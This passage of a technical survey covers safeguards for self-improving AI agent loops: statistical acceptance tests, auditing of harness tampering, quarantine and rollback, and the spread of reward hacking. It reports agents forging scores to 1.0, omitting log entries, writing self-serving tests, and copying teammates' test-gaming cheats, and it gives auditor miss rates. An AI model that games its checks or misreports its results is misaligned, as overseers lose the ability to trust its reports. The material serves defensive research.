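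The experiment also shows little sign of the problem that distinguishes REUSE from simpler corrections, since the Bonferroni rule ignores adaptive proposals and still made no false acceptances. False acceptances did little harm here. The rule of choosing the best score made 75 of them and finished with the same gain as REUSE. The worst one lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for the losses. With 2,000 items, the best-score rule's final score overstated the true gain by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE.

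The test on the evaluation set still helped when the screening was weak. To weaken the screening, the researchers cut the development set to 500 records and let through any candidate with a higher score on it. Over ten runs with 10,000 evaluation items, REUSE rejected all nine useless or harmful candidates that reached it and accepted 47 changes, none of them a false acceptance. Without the test, the loop made six false acceptances.

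REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain without using the held-out records. With 2,000 items, adding up the guaranteed minimum gains of the accepted changes gave 0.92 points on average, because each change has its own margin of error. Comparing the final program directly with the original, at a separate 5% error level, guaranteed 3.10 points. With 10,000 items, the direct comparison guaranteed 5.33 of the 7.19 points. A builder who has to report progress from a reused evaluation set can therefore certify a much higher minimum by storing the original version's results.

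All these results come from one dataset and one small proposer. The items were independent records with a right or wrong answer, and the evaluation sets were far larger than those of most agent benchmarks. With 50 tasks, the smallest detectable gain under the formula would be 17 points, even in the first round.

### TRUST: limiting the share of harmful changes

A rule that aims for no false acceptances will reject many real improvements. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a method, TRUST, that instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by more than a tolerated amount. In their main experiments, they tolerated losses of less than 10 percentage points and capped this share at 30%.

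TRUST makes a decision in five steps.

1. Set the error level for this round from what remains of the 30% budget. By default, a run of 30 rounds spends one percentage point of the budget per round. The error level is that amount multiplied by one more than the number of acceptances so far.
2. Adjust the level. A language model reads the proposed change and the history, and raises the level for promising candidates or lowers it for doubtful ones. It has to do this before the test begins.
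3. Draw tasks at random from a fixed pool and score both versions on each.
4. Update a running stake after each task, as in PACE, but measure the candidate against the incumbent's score minus the tolerated loss.
5. Accept the candidate if the stake reaches 1 divided by the error level.

At the default level, the stake has to reach 100 before the first acceptance but only about 17 after five acceptances. The standard can relax because the target is the share of acceptances that are mistakes, and one mistake is a smaller share of six acceptances than of one. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model's judgment, since bad advice only means the budget is spent on the wrong candidates. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this advice and 43.8% without it, a difference well within the uncertainty of the runs.

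The update in step 4 multiplies the stake by

1 + η · (Y − u) / u, with u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζ · β

Here η is the fraction of the stake that TRUST bets, and Y is the difference between the two scores, rescaled so that 0.5 means a tie. The tolerated loss is ε, ζ is the chance that the task comes from those already used in the run, and β is an allowance for data reuse.

With a tolerated loss of 10 points and no reuse, u is 0.45, so a tie counts as evidence in the candidate's favour. If TRUST bets half the stake each time and allows for full reuse, about 110 ties in a row are enough to reach 100. An edit that changes nothing can therefore pass. So can a series of edits that each lose 9 points, because losses that small aren't harmful under the guarantee's definition.

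The guarantee also depends on an assumption about reused tasks. The proposer may have seen earlier results on these tasks, so its candidates may do better on them than on new ones. Gao and colleagues assume that this advantage averages at most β for a harmful candidate, and they set β to 0.01 on the rescaled score, or 2 percentage points on the ordinary one. They do not offer a way to determine β from data. A proposer that reads complete failure records could easily gain more than 2 points, whereas one that sees only decisions probably gains less. REUSE avoids the assumption by restricting what the proposer sees.

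In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, 23.3% of accepted changes brought no improvement when there was no allowance. The share fell to 10% at β = 0.01 and to zero at 0.03. The final gain was highest at 0.01. Each figure comes from only a few runs, so the results support having some allowance more than they support a particular value.

The main comparison covered HotpotQA, a reading test called DROP and a programming test called APPS, each with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The loop edited the harness over 30 rounds, with five runs for each combination of test and model. The acceptance rules used 200 validation tasks, and 300 others measured true performance. The table shows averages over the six combinations. Its last column gives the largest fall from an earlier level of performance during a run.

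| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted changes with no improvement | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 4.96 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.11% | 0.01 points |
| SGM-H, limits any false acceptance in the run | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 0.05 points |

The third column is stricter than TRUST's own target because it counts every change that failed to help, not just those that lost 10 points or more. TRUST did far better than its guarantee required. But its 2.78% comes from two of the 30 runs and PACE's 1.11% from one, which is too few to rank the two rules on false acceptances.

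TRUST's lead over PACE in final gain is more than twice its standard error, and TRUST was ahead in all six combinations. Its lead over the simple rule is little more than one standard error, and the simple rule finished ahead in two combinations. But the simple rule is clearly unstable, and on APPS with DeepSeek-V4-Flash its performance at some point fell by 8.5 points on average.

SGM-H, an earlier method that divides one error budget over the run, accepted only three changes in all 30 runs, and a variant with a different test accepted none. With 200 validation tasks, limiting the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run prevented almost all progress. REUSE wasn't part of this comparison, but its formula suggests it would have the same problem. If a candidate differed from the incumbent on a fifth of 200 tasks, the first test could only detect a gain of about 10 points or more, even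 with one candidate per test.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on how much data the builder has and how much harm a bad acceptance can do.

| Rule | What it limits | Protection when the proposer learns from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | Nothing | None |
| PACE | The chance that each useless candidate passes | None in theory |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | None in theory |
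| REUSE | The chance of any false acceptance in the run | Full, if only decisions reach the proposer |
| TRUST | The expected share of acceptances that lose more than the tolerated amount | Holds if the advantage from reuse stays below the allowance |

With thousands of evaluation items that are quick to run, as in the forest data, a builder can use REUSE if a development set filters the candidates first. With one or two hundred tasks, PACE or TRUST is more realistic, preferably with a smaller bet for PACE and a tolerated loss well below 10 points for TRUST. If a loop can easily undo a bad change, even the simple rule may be enough, since it did as well as REUSE on the forest data. The final version would then need a test on data that the search has never used.

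Small gains take many test items to detect under every rule, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many. Letting the proposer combine several promising edits on the development set and test them together, as REUSE did, often reduces the testing needed, but a harmful edit can pass alongside useful ones.

An acceptance test can also be too strict for deciding which agents enter the archive, since it would have excluded the low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. A loop that keeps an archive can admit any working agent as a possible parent and use the test only to decide which version people will use.

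Training scripts add another source of luck, their random starting weights. A paired test on images compares two trained classifiers, not the scripts that produced them, so retraining the same script from different weights might remove a gain that passed the test. Sun and colleagues trained each of their programs only once, with a fixed random seed, so their guarantee applies to the resulting models. If the builder wants to reuse the script, the controller should train both versions several times and compare the averages. A second run before acceptance, as in the Veritas loop, is the version of this check that takes the least compute.

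An acceptance test cannot correct a corrupted score. Suppose a script has trained on the search images and its accuracy rises from 86.2% to 91%, with 54 wins and 6 losses among the 60 disagreements. A useless candidate would do that well about once in 20 billion tries. PACE would usually accept the script after about a dozen disagreements, and REUSE would accept it in the first round. A hacked scorer causes the same problem. REUSE defines true performance as the average score over all possible items, so a program that exploits the scorer on every item counts as a real improvement. More data makes the false gain look more certain, so isolation, leakage checks and verification have to come before the statistics.

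## Auditing changes that later versions inherit

Some bad changes will pass every test in the loop. In a loop that improves classifiers, a bad change mainly affects the scripts built on it, but in a loop that edits an agent's own harness, the accepted code also writes the next edits and may help run, score, record or choose later versions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a backdoor that survives evaluation becomes a permanent part of the lineage once the system saves it. The loop therefore needs a way to find bad changes after accepting them and undo their effects.

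### How one edit affects later versions

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a large, mostly harmless change to a harness in which two lines replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Every later version that inherits those lines reports a perfect score, so the scores no longer show which later edits help.

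Keeping the official scorer outside the agent's reach prevents this. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that keeps proof checking, scoring and benchmark management in a part that no agent can edit. But an agent's notes and logs can still mislead later versions. In HyperAgents, the agents built a performance tracker and a memory file, which later versions read before making changes. According to one entry, generation 66 had accepted 94% of the papers it reviewed because of an over-correction in generation 65. The next version tightened its criteria in response. If the tracker had stored a wrong figure, that version would have corrected a problem that didn't exist, even with a perfect official scorer.

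A bad edit can also affect which versions become parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent's own code choose the next parents. A faulty agent could then misdirect the search even if its own score was poor. The average test score was 0.491 when agents chose the parents, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason to let agents choose parents.

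### From a failed audit to a clean version

Suppose agent 7 adds a tool that retries failed commands, and the same edit makes its log leave out commands that time out. Agents 12, 15 and 23 descend from agent 7, and agent 23 is now the incumbent. The loop can deal with this in six steps.

1. **Record every change and its parent.** For each version, the controller stores the parent, the exact difference in code, the score, and the versions of the scorer and tasks. Agents can't write to this record. Without parent links, nobody can tell which versions inherited the faulty log. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with ADAS, a system that searches for better agent designs, because its published files didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the lineages.
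2. **Audit the change.** A person or model outside the lineage compares the old code with the new and identifies any suspicious lines. Ideally this happens before the version can become a parent.
3. **Quarantine the version and its descendants.** The controller stops using agents 7, 12, 15 and 23 as parents or proposers, and returns to the best version with no known fault in its ancestry. It also sets aside any notes or tools that the four agents left in shared storage. It deletes nothing, because the audit may be wrong.
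4. **Rescore them.** The controller removes the faulty lines from each descendant and tests it again with the trusted scorer. Agent 23 may keep most of its gain if its later edits were sound.
5. **Roll back if repair fails.** The loop restarts from agent 7's parent and reapplies the useful later edits, testing them as it goes.
6. **Require approval before release.** A person approves the exact version that will leave the loop.

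A faulty note is easy to delete, but Zhou and colleagues explain that changes to an agent's architecture or to the model's weights are harder to trace and reverse because they can influence more decisions.

Descendants can also inherit permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units of money. If two successors each receive a copy of that permission, they can spend 200 units between them. In Zhu and Wang's system, successors must share what remains of the original budget. Revoking an ancestor's permission disables every descendant that depends on it, including any that were offline at the time. A rollback creates a new version with a new number, so restoring old code doesn't restore money that has already been spent.

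The system made the right decision in all 32 of its registered test cases, including when the researchers applied it to a modified editing tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it controls only actions that pass through its gate, and it can't determine whether an agent's code is correct.

Full clean-up remains largely untested. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a quarantine method that stops agents from retrieving a bad skill again but doesn't repair descendants that have already used it. The survey treats rollback with deletion checks as a requirement, not an established defence. A builder can rehearse the procedure by planting a harmless marked edit, letting a few generations inherit it, and checking whether the controller finds every copy.

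### What counts as harness tampering

Wang and colleagues classify each bad edit by where it acts and what it violates. An edit can act on execution (running a version), evaluation (turning its output into a score or judgment), selection, recording, or propagation (passing material to later versions). It can violate one of seven obligations, shown here with invented examples:

| Obligation | Edit that violates it |
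|---|---|
| Measurement validity | Counts finished tasks as solved tasks |
| Representational fidelity | Saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | Skips a required step of the evaluation |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Reads held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Overwrites a test file |
| Provenance and source attribution | Credits one version with another version's result |
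| Required-set completeness | Leaves failed tasks out of the average |

The two lines that save an accuracy of 1.0 are a recording edit that violates representational fidelity. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent made the same kind of edit when it stopped writing tool-use markers to its log.

Auditors have to decide whether a change is tampering by comparing the code before and after it, ignoring the model's intent and whether the change raised the score. This makes the test practical, since intent is hard to establish, but it also means that an honest mistake in a log counts as tampering.

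### Testing auditors with planted edits

Nobody had reliably labelled the bad edits in real runs, so Wang and colleagues planted their own. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. In each pair, one edit violated an obligation, while the other appeared to do the same job in the same place without violating any. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor couldn't identify the bad one by its style. People checked the quality of a subset.

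In one task, the auditor judged lines that the researchers pointed out. In the other, it had to find the bad lines in the whole change.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the lines | Planted faults found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
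| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for auditing | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Across the 1,801 samples in the search task, Luna cost less than half a cent per sample and Sol about 14 cents, so a loop could afford to have Luna audit every change. The trained Qwen model found almost as many faults as Opus 5, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

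The auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong. In the search task, no auditor named the right obligation for more than 61.3% of the planted faults, or the right role for more than 53.3%. Their findings are more useful for showing a reviewer which lines to check than for deciding how to repair them.

Sol may rank first at finding faults partly because it wrote them. The harmless partner edits remove stylistic clues, but Sol may still find it easier to spot the kinds of tampering it would think of itself.

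### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 edits, of which 80 (8%) are bad, and Luna performs as it did on the planted edits. Luna finds 74.9% of the bad edits, or about 60. It also flags 6.3% of the 920 harmless edits, or about 58. About half of the 118 flags are wrong, and 20 bad edits remain in the archive.

As with hacks, a larger share of flags are wrong when bad edits are rarer. If 20% of the edits were bad, three in four flags would be correct. Replacing Luna with Sol in the original example would catch nine more bad edits but add 28 false alarms.

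False alarms are especially harmful in a lineage, because quarantining one early version also removes everything built on it. If each harmless edit independently has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, a lineage of ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one flag. The first flag should therefore only pause the branch until a stronger model or a person has looked at the flagged lines. As with scored programs, a finding is easier to confirm or reject if it comes with a test. For the faulty log, the reviewer can run a command that times out and check whether the timeout appears in the log.

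### Findings in five real systems

Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit published runs of five systems. The fifth, ScientistOne, carries out research and edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Prominent role | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) | Unknown |
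| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 |

The range of 18% to 85% is not a reliable estimate of how often agents tamper with their harnesses, because the real edits had no verified labels and all the findings came from one model. The researchers checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, which is reassuring but doesn't confirm the individual findings.

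False alarms alone could account for a large share of the flagged iterations. An iteration can contain many edits, and one with ten harmless edits would have the same 48% chance of being flagged as the lineage above. The true chance may be lower, because the researchers designed the harmless planted edits to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits may look less suspicious. Systems that make larger changes in each iteration would still tend to have a larger share of their iterations flagged, even if their edits were equally sound.

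Luna classed 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, about 250, as acting on evaluation. The agents couldn't edit the official scorer, so these findings can't be rewrites of it. Some may concern the agents' own performance trackers, and others the code for the tasks themselves, since two of the tasks were judging papers and grading mathematics. A fault in such code can mislead later versions, but it is less serious than a forged official score.

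The evidence on persistence is stronger. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Even if half of the findings were false, the average final HyperAgents agent would still carry two or three real ones. Choosing agents by score clearly didn't remove them. This doesn't show that selection favoured tampering, because at 0.94 findings per iteration, a lineage of six typical changes would contain about as many findings as the average final agent.

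### Measuring what an auditor misses

A builder can estimate an auditor's miss rate by planting faults in copies of the loop's own changes. If the auditor catches all 59 planted faults, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because an auditor that missed 5% of faults would catch all 59 only about 4.9% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the auditor misses one, the builder needs a total of 93 planted faults, with no other misses, to support the same claim.

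The result applies only to faults of the kind planted, and real faults may be harder to spot than any the builder thought of. If the builder spreads 59 faults evenly over the seven obligations, each gets about eight, and catching all eight only shows that the miss rate for that obligation is below about 31%. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which tests independent checking of software written by agents, used 46 planted faults in three services and had other companies' models write two of them. Using several authors is sensible, but even a perfect result on 46 faults would only put the miss rate below 6.3%.

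The builder should also plant harmless counterparts to the faults, because otherwise an auditor that flags every change will appear perfect. The builder also has to keep the planted faults out of the real archive, where later versions could inherit them.

### When agents write their own tests

An agent that can edit its own tests can make a bad change look good without touching the official scorer. Guo, Cao and colleagues studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using agents that write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could edit both the playing program and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured true performance separately, on a version of the game whose controls behaved slightly differently, and never showed the agents the results.

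In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's *Pong* program scored a perfect 1.00 on the agent's tests and the lowest possible score in the game. This can happen without cheating, because an agent's tests may cover only easy situations or contain the same mistake as the program.

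Some agents also lost abilities they had already gained. In one run of *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed close to 100%.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for improving the tests. One allowed the agent only to make them stricter, and the other required the program to beat a trivial opponent or baseline. On *Breakout*, each rule produced worse final programs than no rule for four of six models. A formula explains why such rules have limited power:

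α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here α is the chance of rejecting a sound change and β the chance of accepting one that makes the program worse. TV measures how much the evidence available to the agent differs between sound and harmful changes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. Only evidence that separates the two cases better can lower this minimum.

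The researchers' own method, SEAL, keeps the agent's tests for debugging but adds a hidden audit that the agent can't edit. The audit compares each new program with the current one. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests, so tests written for the rejected program aren't used to evaluate the next one. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted its change.

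SEAL improved the average final *Breakout* score for all six models, from a range of 5.4–19.1 to 13.5–35.1, with three runs per model. These runs didn't all use the same number of proposals. In a smaller comparison of four models, where the runs did use the same number, the average was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A loop that used the agent's own tests to decide when to restore the old version reached 13.9, so about 80% of the gain came without the hidden audit, probably because the loop could return to an earlier version. The many worthless self-scores are a stronger reason to add an outside audit than this comparison is.

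Like TRUST, SEAL lets small losses pass, and these can add up. A builder can prevent this by occasionally comparing the current version with a much older one. The audit can also be wrong. One accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Whether to show rejected work to later agents

Even a hack that the loop rejects can influence later versions if the agents writing them can read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct program failed. Vaid prohibited the agents from writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told them to report if a task was impossible. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after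 seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

Marking the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 (34%) cheated. Even when the reviewer rejected a cheat, the record still contained a working example of how to pass the test.

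Honest failures had a smaller effect. In small teams, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Those agents may have inferred from the failures that honest work couldn't succeed.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. With no labels in the record, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Starting a fresh agent also helped. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Among fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

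These rates depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model copied hacks from shared code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They also found that hacking can continue after the agent that started it has left, though it tends to fade where honest solutions are plentiful. Vaid's task gave honest agents no way to pass. Most improvement loops allow honest gains, but late in a search, when such gains are rare, the loop may resemble Vaid's task.

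The Vesper circle-packing experiment fits this pattern. When agents could search earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged about twice the share of the stronger model's candidates than it did when they could not, though each condition had only two runs.

The evidence favours hiding the code of rejected hacks from later proposers and keeping it in a private record for auditors. The same applies to an accepted hack that an audit later overturns, because labelling it as overturned did not prevent most of the copying. HyperAgents would need a filter for this, since each agent can read the whole archive. A loop should still share the results of failures that were not hacks. The HyperAgents version that tightened its reviewing criteria did so because it could read about an earlier failure.

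Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected hack stops hacks from spreading, but suggests this as future research. A builder can test it by starting two copies of a loop from the same archive, hiding the rejected hacks in one, and counting the new hacks in each.

### Approval before release

Even in a fast loop, a person can review the few versions that will be used outside it. The reviewer should see the full difference between the new version and the last approved one, because the latest edit may be harmless while a bad edit from 50 versions earlier is still in the code. The reviewer also needs any unresolved audit findings from the versions it descends from, and its score on data that the search never used.

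It helps to decide in advance what evidence a release needs. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a person approves a "Verification Contract" that specifies this evidence, so the coding agent can't choose whichever tests its program happens to pass. Zhu and Wang let a candidate submit its own report as evidence but don't let it activate itself. Their system also does not count multiple approvals as independent if the candidate controls all the approvers.

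The approval should cover one exact version of the code, which the controller can identify by a checksum. Any later edit, including one the agent makes to itself while in use, needs a new approval. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them. Separating release from search gives reviewers more time, because the loop can keep testing new versions in its sandbox while the last approved version stays in use.

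## Ordering the checks and counting their cost in speed

Every check takes time that the loop could spend on new candidates. A check can also save time, because a candidate that fails early skips the slow steps after it. Whether a check saves time overall depends on how long it takes, how many candidates it rejects and when it runs.

### Expected time per candidate

The average time per candidate is each step's time multiplied by the chance that a candidate gets that far, added up over all the steps. If step i takes cᵢ seconds and passes a share pᵢ of the candidates that reach it, the average is

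c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Suppose the builder of the classifier loop has three checks to run before full training:

| Check | Time | Candidates rejected | Time ÷ rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that look for leaks in the code | 3 s | 5% | 60 s |
| Short trial run | 120 s | 50% | 240 s |
| Review by a language model | 60 s | 10% | 600 s |

In this order, the checks take an average of 3 + 0.95 × 120 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 60 = 145.5 seconds per candidate. Running them from fastest to slowest would take 162.6 seconds, and running them from highest rejection rate to lowest would take 151.4.

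The last column gives the best order. It shows how many seconds a check spends per rejection, and the check with the lowest figure should go first. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove this by swapping neighbours. Running check A before check B costs c_A + p_A·c_B, and the reverse order costs c_B + p_B·c_A. A should go first if

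c_A / (1 − p_A) ≤ c_B / (1 − p_B)

Any order that breaks this rule has two adjacent checks that the builder can swap without adding time, and repeating such swaps produces the sorted order.

The proof assumes that the checks are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. Real checks overlap. For example, the reviewer might also have rejected a script that crashes in the trial run. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of this area of mathematics, reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of tests grows. But a loop has few checks, and five checks have only 120 possible orders. The builder can run all five on a few hundred old candidates, without stopping at the first rejection, and calculate how long each order would have taken.

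The rule also accounts only for time. A trial run before the review executes code that nobody has read, so that order makes sense only inside a good sandbox. The sandbox and the protections around the scorer have to be working whenever code runs, so they have no place in the order.

### Reviewing before or after training

Suppose training takes 1,200 seconds and a review takes 60. The loop can review every script before training, or train everything and review only the best-scoring 10%. If the review rejects a share r of the scripts, the average times are:

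- **Review first:** 60 + (1 − r) × 1,200 seconds
- **Review afterwards:** 1,200 + 0.1 × 60 = 1,206 seconds

Reviewing before training is faster if the review rejects more than 4.5% of candidates (r > 0.045). The ordering rule, which compares each check's time divided by its rejection rate, gives the same threshold. Training and then keeping only the top 10% rejects 90% of candidates, and 1,200/0.9 equals 60/0.045.

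Vesper's reviewer flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates in one condition and 16.6% in another. At those rates, reviewing first would save 3% or 12% of the time in this example. These savings are modest, given that the reviewer would no longer see the score and the output. Reviewing first is easier to justify when runs are long. With a 30-minute run, it saves time if the reviewer flags more than 3% of candidates.

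Runs in Anthropic's alignment experiments were about that long, and Chen and colleagues put the review before training. An agent had to submit its code and a short paper describing the method. One monitor read the code and rejected any method that used evaluation data or learned from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in substance. Approval covered only that exact code, and the evaluator scored nothing else, so agents couldn't get a harmless script approved and then run a different one.

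The 4.5% threshold applies when each script is reviewed and then trained before the next review starts. If the reviewer is a language model on another company's servers, it can read the next script while the graphics processor trains the current one. With enough scripts waiting, every rejection then saves processor time, even at a rejection rate of 1%. The builder should then compare what the two steps cost in money, not how long they take.

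### Good candidates lost to false alarms

If three independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good candidates, together they reject about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). The loop then has to produce about 17% more candidates to end up with as many good ones as it would without the checks. Changing the order of the checks doesn't reduce this loss, because a good candidate has to pass all three.

If a stronger reviewer re-examines every rejected candidate and clears four out of five false alarms, each check wrongly rejects only 1% of good candidates and the total loss falls to 3%. This is practical if the checks reject few candidates. When a check rejects half of all candidates, the second review may take more time than the recovered candidates are worth.

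### Cheap tests first

An evaluation cascade splits scoring into stages. In AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues describe it, a new program first runs at small scale, which catches broken code, and then runs on increasingly difficult sets of test cases. It moves on only if it did well enough in all the earlier stages. OpenEvolve works similarly, and Ishibashi and colleagues ran it with fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but it stops filtering once nearly every candidate scores above it.

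The check that takes the least compute may not need to call the model being used. *EvoViM* (2026) describes a loop that improves the program around a vision model. The loop first replays recorded observations to each new program, with a stand-in for the model that calls every tool once. This exposes broken tools without any requests to the real model. Programs that pass then run on development episodes, and the loop scores the final program on held-out episodes.

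*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a cascade saves in loops that edit an agent's harness. The experiments used two search programs, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, and four benchmarks of question answering, fact checking and instruction following. Each run made 80 proposals. The cascade tried each candidate on 60 of the 300 search tasks and ran it on the other 240 only if its score met a top-25% threshold. The table gives the resources used as a share of what it would take to run every proposal on every task, along with scores on separate test tasks.

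| Method | Cost, ShinkaEvolve | Test score | Cost, AdaEvolve | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks for every candidate | 84.4% | 69.7% | 99.2% | 70.9% |
| Cascade | 46.6% | 69.5% | 56.0% | 70.1% |
| EvalAlloc | 43.8% | 70.8% | 46.4% | 72.3% |
| No scores until the search ends | 22.0% | 67.8% | 23.1% | 64.0% |

The cascade did little more than half the work of full evaluation and scored less than a point lower on average. Individual results varied more. On the reading test DROP with AdaEvolve, the cascade finished 6.4 points behind, while on another benchmark it finished about 2 points ahead. With three runs per setting, most of these differences could be due to chance. For ShinkaEvolve, the cascade saved a smaller share of tokens than of tasks, because better candidates tended to use more tokens per task.

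Luo and colleagues propose EvalAlloc, which tests the first ten candidates on every task and uses the results to find the tasks that best separate good candidates from bad ones. It tests each later candidate on 60 tasks, 54 of which are the same for all of them. When the search ends, EvalAlloc narrows down the candidates by successive halving. It tests all of them on 30 tasks, the best 30 on 60, the best 15 on 120, and the best eight on all 300, reusing any results it already has. Without successive halving, the ShinkaEvolve score fell by 1.7 points.

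Testing candidates on the same tasks matters because neither then gets an easier set. Luo and colleagues compared pairs of candidates whose full scores were within 3 points of each other. Using a common set of informative tasks ranked 73% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% when each candidate got a separate draw of informative tasks.

A quick stage is good at removing bad candidates but poor at recognizing small gains. Suppose a harness loop has 1,000 tasks, and its first stage runs 200 of them and drops any candidate that scores below the incumbent. If the two versions differ on 6% of tasks, this stage drops about 44% of candidates with no true gain and about 23% of those with a true gain of one point. A candidate that is five points worse and differs on 10% of tasks almost never passes. The first threshold should therefore be somewhat below the incumbent's score.

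Candidates that a loop rejects normally never get a full evaluation, so good ones can be lost unnoticed. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model decide which programs deserve a full evaluation, then fully evaluates a random 30% of those the model rejects. If the model has rejected 300 programs and three of the 90 sampled are good, it has probably rejected about ten good ones in all. The model uses these results to revise its written strategy. On one task, it requested partial evaluations at first but was discarding most proposals by the end, which is sensible when real gains have become rare.

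The method needed 59–82% fewer full evaluations to match ShinkaEvolve's final score on two tasks, circle packing and a harness for competition mathematics. The circle-packing result is more convincing because its scorer is exact. The mathematics result is the best score on the same 30 problems that guided the search, so luck may have inflated it. The savings also don't count 50 evaluations from earlier runs that were used for the first strategy. Letting some rejected programs through at random suits checks of quality, but a program rejected as a hack should not return to the pool of parents this way.

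### Stopping a run early

In the classifier example, testing on fewer images would save almost no time, because training takes up nearly all of each run. The loop can save more by stopping weak scripts early. Suppose it compares each script with the incumbent's record at 300 of the 1,200 seconds and stops the worse half. The average run then takes 300 + 0.5 × 900 = 750 seconds, so the loop can try 1.6 times as many scripts in the same total time.

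Stopping scripts early can discard good ones that start slowly. A larger network with a penalty on large weights, like the edit in AlphaEvolve's sample reply, may well be behind at five minutes and ahead at twenty. A loop that always stops slow starters will gradually favour scripts that learn quickly but end with worse results. Letting a few randomly chosen slow starters continue shows how often the loop would have stopped a good script.

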